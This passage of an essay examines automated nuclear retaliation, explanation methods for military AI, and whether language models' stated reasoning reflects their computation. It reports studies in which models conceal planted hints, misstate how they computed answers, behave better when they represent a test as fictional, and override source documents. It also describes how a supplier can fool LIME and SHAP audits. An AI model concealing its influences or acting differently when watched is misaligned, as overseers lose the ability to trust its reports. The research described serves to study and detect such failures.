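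None of the three famous false alarms would have satisfied these conditions, because no bomb had exploded. A leader who trusted Perimeter could also risk waiting when a warning came in, since retaliation no longer depended on his staying alive. This might well make a mistaken launch less likely. But the conditions were not fully independent, because a single nuclear accident near a command centre could have both set off the sensors and cut the link. The people in the bunker would then have had little outside evidence to help them recognise the mistake. Perimeter is also a poor model for removing people from the decision, since its purpose was to pass the last step to someone who was still alive.

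States have other ways to make retaliation certain. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to commanders in some circumstances, which spread the decision among more people without giving it to a machine. Missile submarines are hard to find and can strike back after an attack, so a country that relies on them has less need to launch on warning. It still needs someone alive to give the order and a way to send it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that a country that got rid of its vulnerable land-based missile silos would no longer have to launch missiles from them before incoming warheads arrived. Its leaders would have more time to decide and less need to save time through automation.

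A more disturbing reason to remove the veto is that doing so might make threats work better. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because everyone expects the leader to back down at the last moment. A leader who hands the decision to a computer can no longer easily back down. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

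In survey experiments, British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Some then read that he had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. Others read that Russian AI would launch automatically if it detected NATO using those weapons. In the first study, with 800 members of the public, respondents thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat. Under that threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent when he controlled the decision.

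The first study was deliberately an easy test, because it told people outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that wording in a second study of about 1,060 members of the public and a third of 117 members of parliament. They describe the evidence from all three as "somewhat inconsistent". When they later summarized the results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they omitted that caution and wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Respondents also read that Western intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe this.

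Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they warn that states may be tempted to build them, and their results give a plausible reason why. The experiments measured whether people found a threat frightening. They did not test whether a machine could tell a NATO missile launch from a false alarm. Any extra credibility the automated threat has comes from the fact that nobody will step in to stop it, which means nobody will stop it when the alarm is false either.

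## Explanation methods and whether they show what a model did

In November 1979, NORAD officers could reject a false warning because satellite and radar data contradicted it. A commander without a second source might hope to find a similar reason for doubt inside the model by using an explanation method, a technique that produces an account of why a model gave a particular output. To help someone who must decide on a strike within minutes, the account would have to be faithful, meaning that it shows what actually determined the output. It would also have to show when the output is wrong, and the commander would have to receive and understand it in time.

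An explanation can accurately show what a model did without helping an analyst catch the model's mistake. Suppose the shape of the chassis did produce the 0.91 score in the drone example, but the vehicle is a plywood decoy with a launcher's outline. A faithful explanation would point to the chassis, which is what an analyst would expect to see if the launcher were real.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

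Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Suppose an air-defence model uses an approaching aircraft's speed and radar signature (the pattern of its radar reflection) to score how threatening it is. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with speed alone, 0.3 with signature alone and 0.9 with both.

Speed's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after the signature. Added first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. Added second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. Its average contribution is therefore 0.45. The signature adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both inputs (0.9) and the score with neither (0.1).

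Lloyd Shapley published this averaging rule in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those features. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee based SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, on this formula.

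Shapley values attribute the model's score to its inputs, and they contain no information about the aircraft that the model did not already have. If an airliner in a steep descent gave the same two readings as a bomber, it would get the same score and the same shares, so the numbers 0.45 and 0.35 cannot show whether the aircraft is an airliner.

Feature attributions also depend on a choice the operator may never see. A model needs a value for every input, so "without speed" must mean that the software substituted another speed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the usual ways of doing this. The software can borrow values from a set of reference cases or average over cases that resemble this one in the remaining features. The two methods agree only if the features are independent of each other, which speed and radar signature surely are not.

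The explanation also depends on the reference cases. Suppose the 0.1 was the average score for ordinary air traffic, and an engineer replaces that traffic with fighters that all fly exactly as fast as this aircraft. Swapping its speed for theirs now changes nothing, so speed gets a share of zero. If the fighters' average score is 0.6, the signature gets the remaining 0.3. The explanation has changed from "mostly speed" to "not speed at all", although the aircraft, the model and the score of 0.9 are the same. Both answers are correct relative to their reference cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should state them.

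Computing SHAP values exactly can also take too long, since two features require four scores but twenty require more than a million. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a smoother alternative, lists this combinatorial growth in computation among SHAP's main limitations. In practice, the software estimates the shares from a sample or uses a shortcut available for certain models, such as those made of decision trees.

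### Heat maps that ignore the model

Explanations for images are usually heat maps that colour each part of the image by its importance to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing the gradient takes little more time than computing the score. If the map of the drone frame highlighted the gravel instead of the vehicle, the analyst would have a good reason to distrust the detection.

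Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of its output should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses one of the network's last layers to mark broad regions. But two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network the researchers randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the classifier.

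In a second experiment, the team trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Some methods still produced maps that clearly highlighted a handwritten digit. An analyst who sees a crisp outline of a vehicle will probably assume that the model relied on the vehicle, but the outline might have come from the photograph alone.

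Later researchers have criticised the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map of pure noise would pass it easily, since noise is different every time. They also argue that a faithful map *should* partly survive randomisation. If the network's lower layers do not respond to a stretch of lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. When they covered the regions that each map rated as important and measured how far the score fell, Guided BackProp clearly did better than the plain gradient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided BackProp passes the randomisation test if the task is designed differently. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text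 classification*, found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out a similarity measure that Binder and colleagues had criticised. The result can depend on which measure is used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after full randomisation had a similarity of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match, but the most important tenth of each map overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The 2018 finding is still a reason not to judge maps by eye, but its conclusions about particular methods are in doubt.

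A more direct check is to test explanation methods on a task where the right explanation is known. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used datasets built from logical rules, so they knew which inputs each answer required. Every heat-map method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least some scenarios. The datasets are artificial, but these failures make it hard to trust the methods when nobody knows the rule a model follows.

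A smooth map does not mean the model's answer is correct. *qZACH-ViT* includes an example in which a new training technique made the map smoother even though the model had misclassified the image.

### Simple models fitted to complex ones

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. The best-known version is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out different patches of the drone frame, and runs each copy through the model. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, that makes

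Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the original model, each x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. If the score collapses whenever the gravel is greyed out, the gravel gets a large weight in g.

The paper that introduced LIME demonstrates it on a classifier deliberately trained badly to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. LIME highlighted the snow as the basis for the classifier's decision. Explanations are most useful in cases like this, where anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call a dog a wolf.

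However, g only approximates f, and it depends on which altered copies the program drew. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when the same cases were explained repeatedly. An analyst who ran LIME twice on one detection could get two different explanations. LIME can also be slow. It needs more computation than the versions of SHAP that exploit a model's structure, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

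The altered copies also create a security problem, because they often look nothing like real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest supplier could get a biased model past an inspector. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered copies. They sent real cases to a model that decided purely by race or sex, and copies to a harmless model that used an irrelevant feature. Because LIME and SHAP learn mostly from the copies, their explanations described the harmless model.

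On two datasets about crime, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first in every test case, and on a dataset about loans it ranked the harmless feature first in 91 per cent. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The attack displaced race or sex from first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, but in only 67 and 71 per cent when the harmless model used two irrelevant features. The disguise also changed some decisions, since the models built to fool SHAP matched the original biased model on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases.

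A contractor could use the same trick to hide a launcher detector's dependence on gravel from an army's acceptance testers. The attack works only if the detector can tell the copies from real data, so more realistic copies should make it harder. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. An enemy normally can't rebuild an army's model, but he has some control over what the drone sees, and Slack and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes too small for a person to notice altered an image's heat map at will.

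### When explanations disagree

An analyst could run several methods and compare the results, as many data scientists do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. They also compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both divided the picture into large segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, or almost no agreement. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86 per cent of the responses were either a rule of thumb, such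 as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

*XALIGN* (2026) still finds cases where SHAP and LIME disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and recommends that analysts look harder at those cases before acting. A headquarters could require a second source whenever two methods conflict. Agreement is less informative because, as *XALIGN* notes, it doesn't prove the model learned anything true. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could make the explanations less confusing but might also remove a useful warning sign.

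Explanations can also differ because the models do, even when the explanation method is the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made identical predictions and found that SHAP ranked their features substantially differently in 35 per cent of comparisons. SHAP may still be working correctly, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways and a faithful explanation should show the difference. But an officer who learns that "speed" drove the alert has learned how this model behaved, which may not explain why the aircraft is dangerous.

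Retraining a single model can have a similar effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable SHAP rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, depending on chance events in training. They propose training at least 25 versions of the model and averaging the explanations, and they say the ranking then flips less than 1 per cent of the time. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. Averaging suits someone who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it does not show a commander what drove a particular recommendation, because only one of the models made it.

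### What an attribution does not imply

Even a stable attribution is easy to misread. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large family of methods that includes SHAP, a positive share for speed does not imply that a faster aircraft would score higher, and a share of zero does not imply that the model ignores speed. These methods are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

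The proof relies on the reference cases. For any behaviour near the aircraft in question and any share for speed, it constructs a model that has both. It does this by fixing the model's behaviour near the aircraft and adjusting it far away, where some of the reference cases lie. Speed can therefore have the same share in two models even though the score rises with speed in one and falls in the other. Someone who sees only the share can do no better than guess which model she has.

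The air-defence example contains a mild case of this. When the aircraft was compared with equally fast fighters, speed had a share of zero. But if the software replaces the aircraft's speed with speeds from ordinary traffic, the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

The theorem describes what could happen with any sufficiently flexible model, including most neural networks, but doesn't prove that the models people actually train behave so badly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used explanation methods to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output responds to the feature at all. SHAP and a related gradient method performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

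The theorem rules out inferring the model's behaviour from the shares. Later papers sometimes overstate it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour directly by changing the feature in small steps and running the model each time to see how the score changes.

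### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "this aircraft would not have triggered the alert if it had been flying 80 knots slower". A program finds such changes by searching through altered inputs. Anyone with access to the model can confirm the result with a single run on the altered input, so the explanation is certain to be faithful about the effect of that change.

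It also shows the operator what to check. If the alert depends on a speed of 80 knots, she can ask whether another radar measured the same speed. This may be the most useful thing any of these methods can do for a commander, because it leads someone to look for independent evidence.

One output usually has many counterfactuals, though. A different signature might also have prevented the alert, and the program's designers decide which change it reports. Some changes describe aircraft that could not exist. For an image, the smallest change that flips the label is often a scatter of tiny pixel adjustments that an analyst could neither see nor learn from. Thackshanaramana adds that a different model with the same predictions could recommend different changes. The statement about 80 knots would also be true if the aircraft were an airliner.

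None of these methods passes the second test by itself, because none compares the output with the world. They can show a person that the model used a bad reason, but only if she recognises it as bad. Snow and gravel are easy to recognise as bad reasons, but a decoy's chassis is not, nor is a bomber's speed that a faulty sensor reports for an airliner.

### What DARPA promised and reported

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017, and Wood credits military researchers with leading the early work in the field. The programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still performed well, and to help users understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) quotes DARPA's promise that new systems would give reasons for their outputs, show where they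 perform well or badly, and help users predict what they will do. Greipl, who wrote the article, regards this as part of an idealised picture in which better technology solves the problems of technology and human judgment matters less and less.

The results were more modest. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who had started the programme, and his colleagues wrote that there was no universal solution and that different users needed different explanations. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The retrospective also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. This is encouraging for the second test, but it is the programme's own account, and the effect on people's decisions needs separate evidence.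 The programme also produced a public collection of software and research papers.

Wood thinks that explanations are valuable mainly to the people who design and repair these systems. This fits the evidence on the methods. An engineer with a month can produce heat maps for a thousand detections, notice that they often highlight gravel, test whether the model relies on it by editing it out of the pictures, and retrain the model on better ones. An occasional misleading map would do little harm. The analyst has one detection and a few minutes, and if her one map is misleading, she has no way to know. Wood also warns that explainability can make people feel that the system is unlikely to make mistakes.

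### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published an article whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be as good as the model itself, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases. She recommends using a model that people can read in the first place.

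A readable threat model might give an aircraft two points for high speed and three for a silent transponder, and raise an alert at five. The operator can quickly see why the alert went off. Better still, anyone can work out beforehand that an airliner with a broken transponder would trigger it in a fast descent. Such a model might be less accurate than a neural network.

Rudin argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age or speed. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may use more than a hundred pieces of information. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. Neither was very accurate, so the example mainly shows that secrecy and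 complexity did not make COMPAS noticeably more accurate.

The pneumonia case provides similar evidence. Researchers had once accepted lower accuracy there to get a model they could read. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported testing a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It ranked patients slightly better than a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees, and its curves exposed the mistake about asthma.

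Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple. In Caraker and colleagues' study, having so many good models also makes SHAP's rankings unstable. The range of good models is a reason to look for a readable one, but it does not guarantee finding one. On large tables, opaque combinations of trees often still perform slightly better.

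Some data in a command system are structured, such as an aircraft's speed, height, heading and transponder replies, so it is realistic to calculate a threat score with a rule that people can read. But the rule's entry for "radar signature" may come from a neural network that has already classified the raw signal. The rule would then pass on the network's mistakes, even though the rule itself was clear.

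Raw signals and images are harder, because a single pixel or radar sample means nothing by itself and a rule about thousands of them would be unreadable. Rudin's group has built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, and it is nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model that people can interpret patch by patch. Unlike Guided BackProp's maps in 2018, this model's maps change substantially when the researchers randomise its weights. With designs like these, the analyst could be more confident that the gravel counted towards the 0.91, but she still wouldn't have a rule for what makes a patch look like part of a launcher.

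The gap is even wider for text, where no model that a person could read from end to end comes close to a language model at summarising forty intercepted messages. A language model will readily give reasons for what it included, but those reasons may not reflect how it produced the summary.

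## Language models' stated reasons and the study of their internals

An officer who wants to know why a language model stressed one intercepted message out of forty can ask it and get an answer in clear prose within seconds, without needing a heat map. Newer systems, called reasoning models, also write out a series of steps before they answer. This seems to remove the opacity, since the officer can apparently read how the software reached its conclusion, much as she could once have questioned the sergeant who did the same job.

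### Reasons, written steps and computation

Suppose the model concludes from the messages that a militia will probably attack on Thursday. It reaches that conclusion through arithmetic inside the network. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it runs all the text so far through its layers. The chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can influence the answer. If the officer asks for a reason after the model has answered, the model's reply cannot have influenced that answer.

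*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a misleading reason of this later kind. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network did ordinary addition, while another part worked like a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as taught in school, and left out the lookup table.

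A chain of thought can also differ from the model's computation. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle writes that the longest side is 16 when it should be 13. It then adds up the sides using 13, without mentioning a correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong total, so the right one must have come partly from work that the model did not write down.

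The written steps may also contribute less than they seem to. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to forecast news events. When one of these models had to answer without reasoning first, its answers to 67 per cent of the test questions were the same as with reasoning, and it stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning first raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

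Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as evidence of how the model works. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 217 relied on the written reasoning to support a central claim about how a system worked or whether it was safe. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. A language model classified the papers, so the counts are rough. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that users may not see the real chain of thought, because some companies show them a paraphrase.

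### Planting a hint

It is hard to compare written reasoning with the computation directly. Researchers therefore plant something in the question that can change the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first has a model answer a multiple-choice question unaided. He then repeats the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint has probably influenced it, and a second model reads the chain of thought to judge whether it acknowledges the hint. The result is a rate:

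faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option).

This line of work began in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often went on to pick that position even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. They gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers instead.

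In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models would acknowledge using hints planted in their prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not treat length as a sign that the stated reasoning was complete.

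Young's rates are higher. He tested 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, and they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. As explanations for the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. The choice of judge matters, since a different grading procedure raised the overall rate for the same responses to 82.6 per cent. These tests therefore cannot give one number for how faithful written reasoning is, but even Young's best model left out the hint in about one case in ten.

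How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young's models acknowledged a hint that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, and a hint that the model itself had given the answer before 35.5 per cent of the time. The result for the professor's opinion is a concern for a headquarters, where superiors often give their opinions. If an officer's question mentions that the general thinks the vehicle is a launcher, the model may agree and leave the general's opinion out of its stated reasons.

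Many acknowledgements of a hint appear in a model's reasoning but not in its final answer. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports that mentions of a planted cue are far more common in the reasoning than in the visible response. A staff that pastes only the answer into a report would omit most of these acknowledgements.

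### What the hint tests leave out

Some researchers think the tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It prefers to think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning. On this view, the text can be informative about difficult work even if it omits easy steps.

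Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, questions with hints toward a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer outright in the data surrounding the question, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 was the worst, picking the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it picked that answer when there was no hint.

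When the hints were complex, the rate at which most models followed them without saying so fell close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but its reasoning nearly always mentioned them. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the other models had failed to work out the hints or had become less inclined to use them once they had to do so in writing. They also found that one model could need written steps for a calculation that another could do with hardly any, so an army could not assume that a result for one model would hold for its replacement.

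Their results indicate that chains of thought are more useful for exposing a long calculation than a simple influence. But many of the influences an intelligence officer should worry about are simple. A model can lean towards the general's opinion, or be swayed by one alarming phrase in a message, without writing out any reasoning.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether convoy A is larger than convoy B and when asked whether B is larger than A. Either argument could persuade an officer who saw only that one.

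In practice the influence may come from a document the software has looked up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as emails that revealed political views. They put the same clue either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. When the clue came through the tool, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring its answer, with drops ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. A standing instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in only seven models. These figures may not carry over to intelligence work, because they concern users' preferences rather than an enemy's movements, but software that searches an archive of reports also gets its material through a tool.

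Newer models' reasoning is not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Reading the network itself

Other researchers try to follow the model's computation instead of the text it writes. They look for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role. In their best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It correctly answered Austin, and they wanted to know whether it first identified the state.

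The researchers first identified the features that were active as the model processed the prompt, including a group that represented Texas. They then traced how the features affected each other and the output. Activity for "Dallas" strengthened the Texas features, which, together with features for "capital", pushed the model towards "Austin". They tested this hypothesis by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer changed as the hypothesis predicted, which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

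The same kind of analysis can reveal a false chain of thought. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers could see from the network's internals that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. The derivation would have looked like an ordinary solution to a reader who did not recalculate the cosine.

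Such accounts are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People needed hours to make sense of the result, even for a short prompt. Forty intercepted messages are much longer than a question about Dallas, and a commander seldom has hours to spend on such an analysis.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented a newer method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in activity affected the words the model was likely to produce then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. They could then translate the activity at any point into a short list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5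 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list, which suggests that the model represented the situation as artificial. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. An army's acceptance test could be misleading in the same way if the software behaves well partly because the scenario looks like an exercise.

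This method also covers only part of what a model does. Most of the network's features lie outside the set it finds. A model can still write fluently with that set suppressed, though it struggles with complex reasoning. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In its basic form, the method recognises only concepts that fit in a single token, so it might list "missile" but not "mobile missile launcher". Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

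A less demanding approach is to train a probe, a small program that reads the network's activity to predict one thing. Sarfati and colleagues trained one to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect forecast, it would rate the correct one higher about 75 per cent of the time. The probe could do this, unlike the attribution methods, because the researchers had trained it on questions with known answers. It therefore needs such answers, as ordinary testing does, and would be hard to build for nuclear warning.

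When Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence given to the model, the probe also correctly predicted, in 84 per cent of cases, whether the stated probability would go up or down. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use readings from successive layers to find where written reasoning begins to differ from the model's computation. An analyst might one day use tools like these to detect that an explanation has left something out, but she would still have to find out what.

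### Checking an intelligence assessment

Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster reads news articles and estimates how likely an event is, which makes it a fairly close match for software that writes intelligence assessments. To see which articles mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and reran the model. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23 per cent), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on identical articles. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since each forecast was an average of only three runs. But an officer who used the written reasoning to identify which reports mattered would probably miss some that affected the forecast.

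They also added a fabricated article to each of 489 questions. On 81.2 per cent of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. The model does very well by the standard of the hint tests, because its reasoning named what had influenced the forecast, but the forecast still rested on something that never happened. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. A person could have discovered the fabrication only by checking the article itself.

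Suppose the assessment in the militia example cites messages 12 and 31. An officer can open message 12 and check whether it mentions an attack on Thursday without knowing whether the chain of thought is faithful. If the message mentions the attack, it supports the claim, whatever happened inside the network. If it is about a delivery of flour on Thursday, the claim loses that support, however careful the reasoning looks.

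Opening the message also lets her check who sent it, who translated it and whether message 31 merely repeats it. If it does, the assessment has only one source, though it appeared to have two. She could not learn any of this by rereading the model's reasoning or asking the model whether it is sure.

The reasoning is still useful as a list of things to check. It may show that the forecast assumes the militia has fuel, which she can look into separately. It can also contain an obvious mistake. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, a study of counting tasks, found that in 434 of 697 wrong responses the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. A careful reader could have rejected many of those without other evidence. But she cannot treat a well-argued paragraph as a substitute for message 12. If nobody has opened that message, the argument built on it has the same support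 as a bare assertion that the attack will happen on Thursday.

A summary can also misrepresent a source it cites. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which models were instructed to work faithfully from documents that the paper calls opposing sources. In 65 per cent of cases, Claude's reasoning justified overriding the document, for example by arguing that it was misinformation. This reasoning would look responsible to someone who had not seen the original instructions. GPT-4o more often departed from the document without saying so. An intelligence officer may need to know exactly what an enemy broadcast claimed, whether or not it was true. Comparing the summary with the transcript would reveal either kind of departure.

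Checking citations does not reveal what the model left out. Message 27 may say that the militia has called off the attack, and nothing in the assessment would lead the officer to it. The staff could borrow the researchers' method and rerun the model, leaving out one message each time. If the estimate fell from 80 to 30 per cent without message 12, they would know to verify that message first. They would learn much less about message 27, since removing a message the model had not used would not change the estimate. To find it, somebody has to read the uncited messages. That takes much of the time the software was supposed to save, and a hurried staff will probably read only the two cited messages out of forty.

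## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

An officer who opens only two of forty messages can miss an error that a more careful officer would catch. Therefore, Premise 4, that a person with final authority would stop enough of the machine's errors, depends on how reviewers behave. Psychologists can test this premise by giving participants advice that the experimenters know is wrong.

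*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to overlook what it did not flag, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgment even when the machine's record is better, leads to under-reliance. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from how often people agreed with the machine. Measuring over-reliance alone is also not enough, because a reviewer who rejected all advice would never over-rely.

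### Volunteers and random advice

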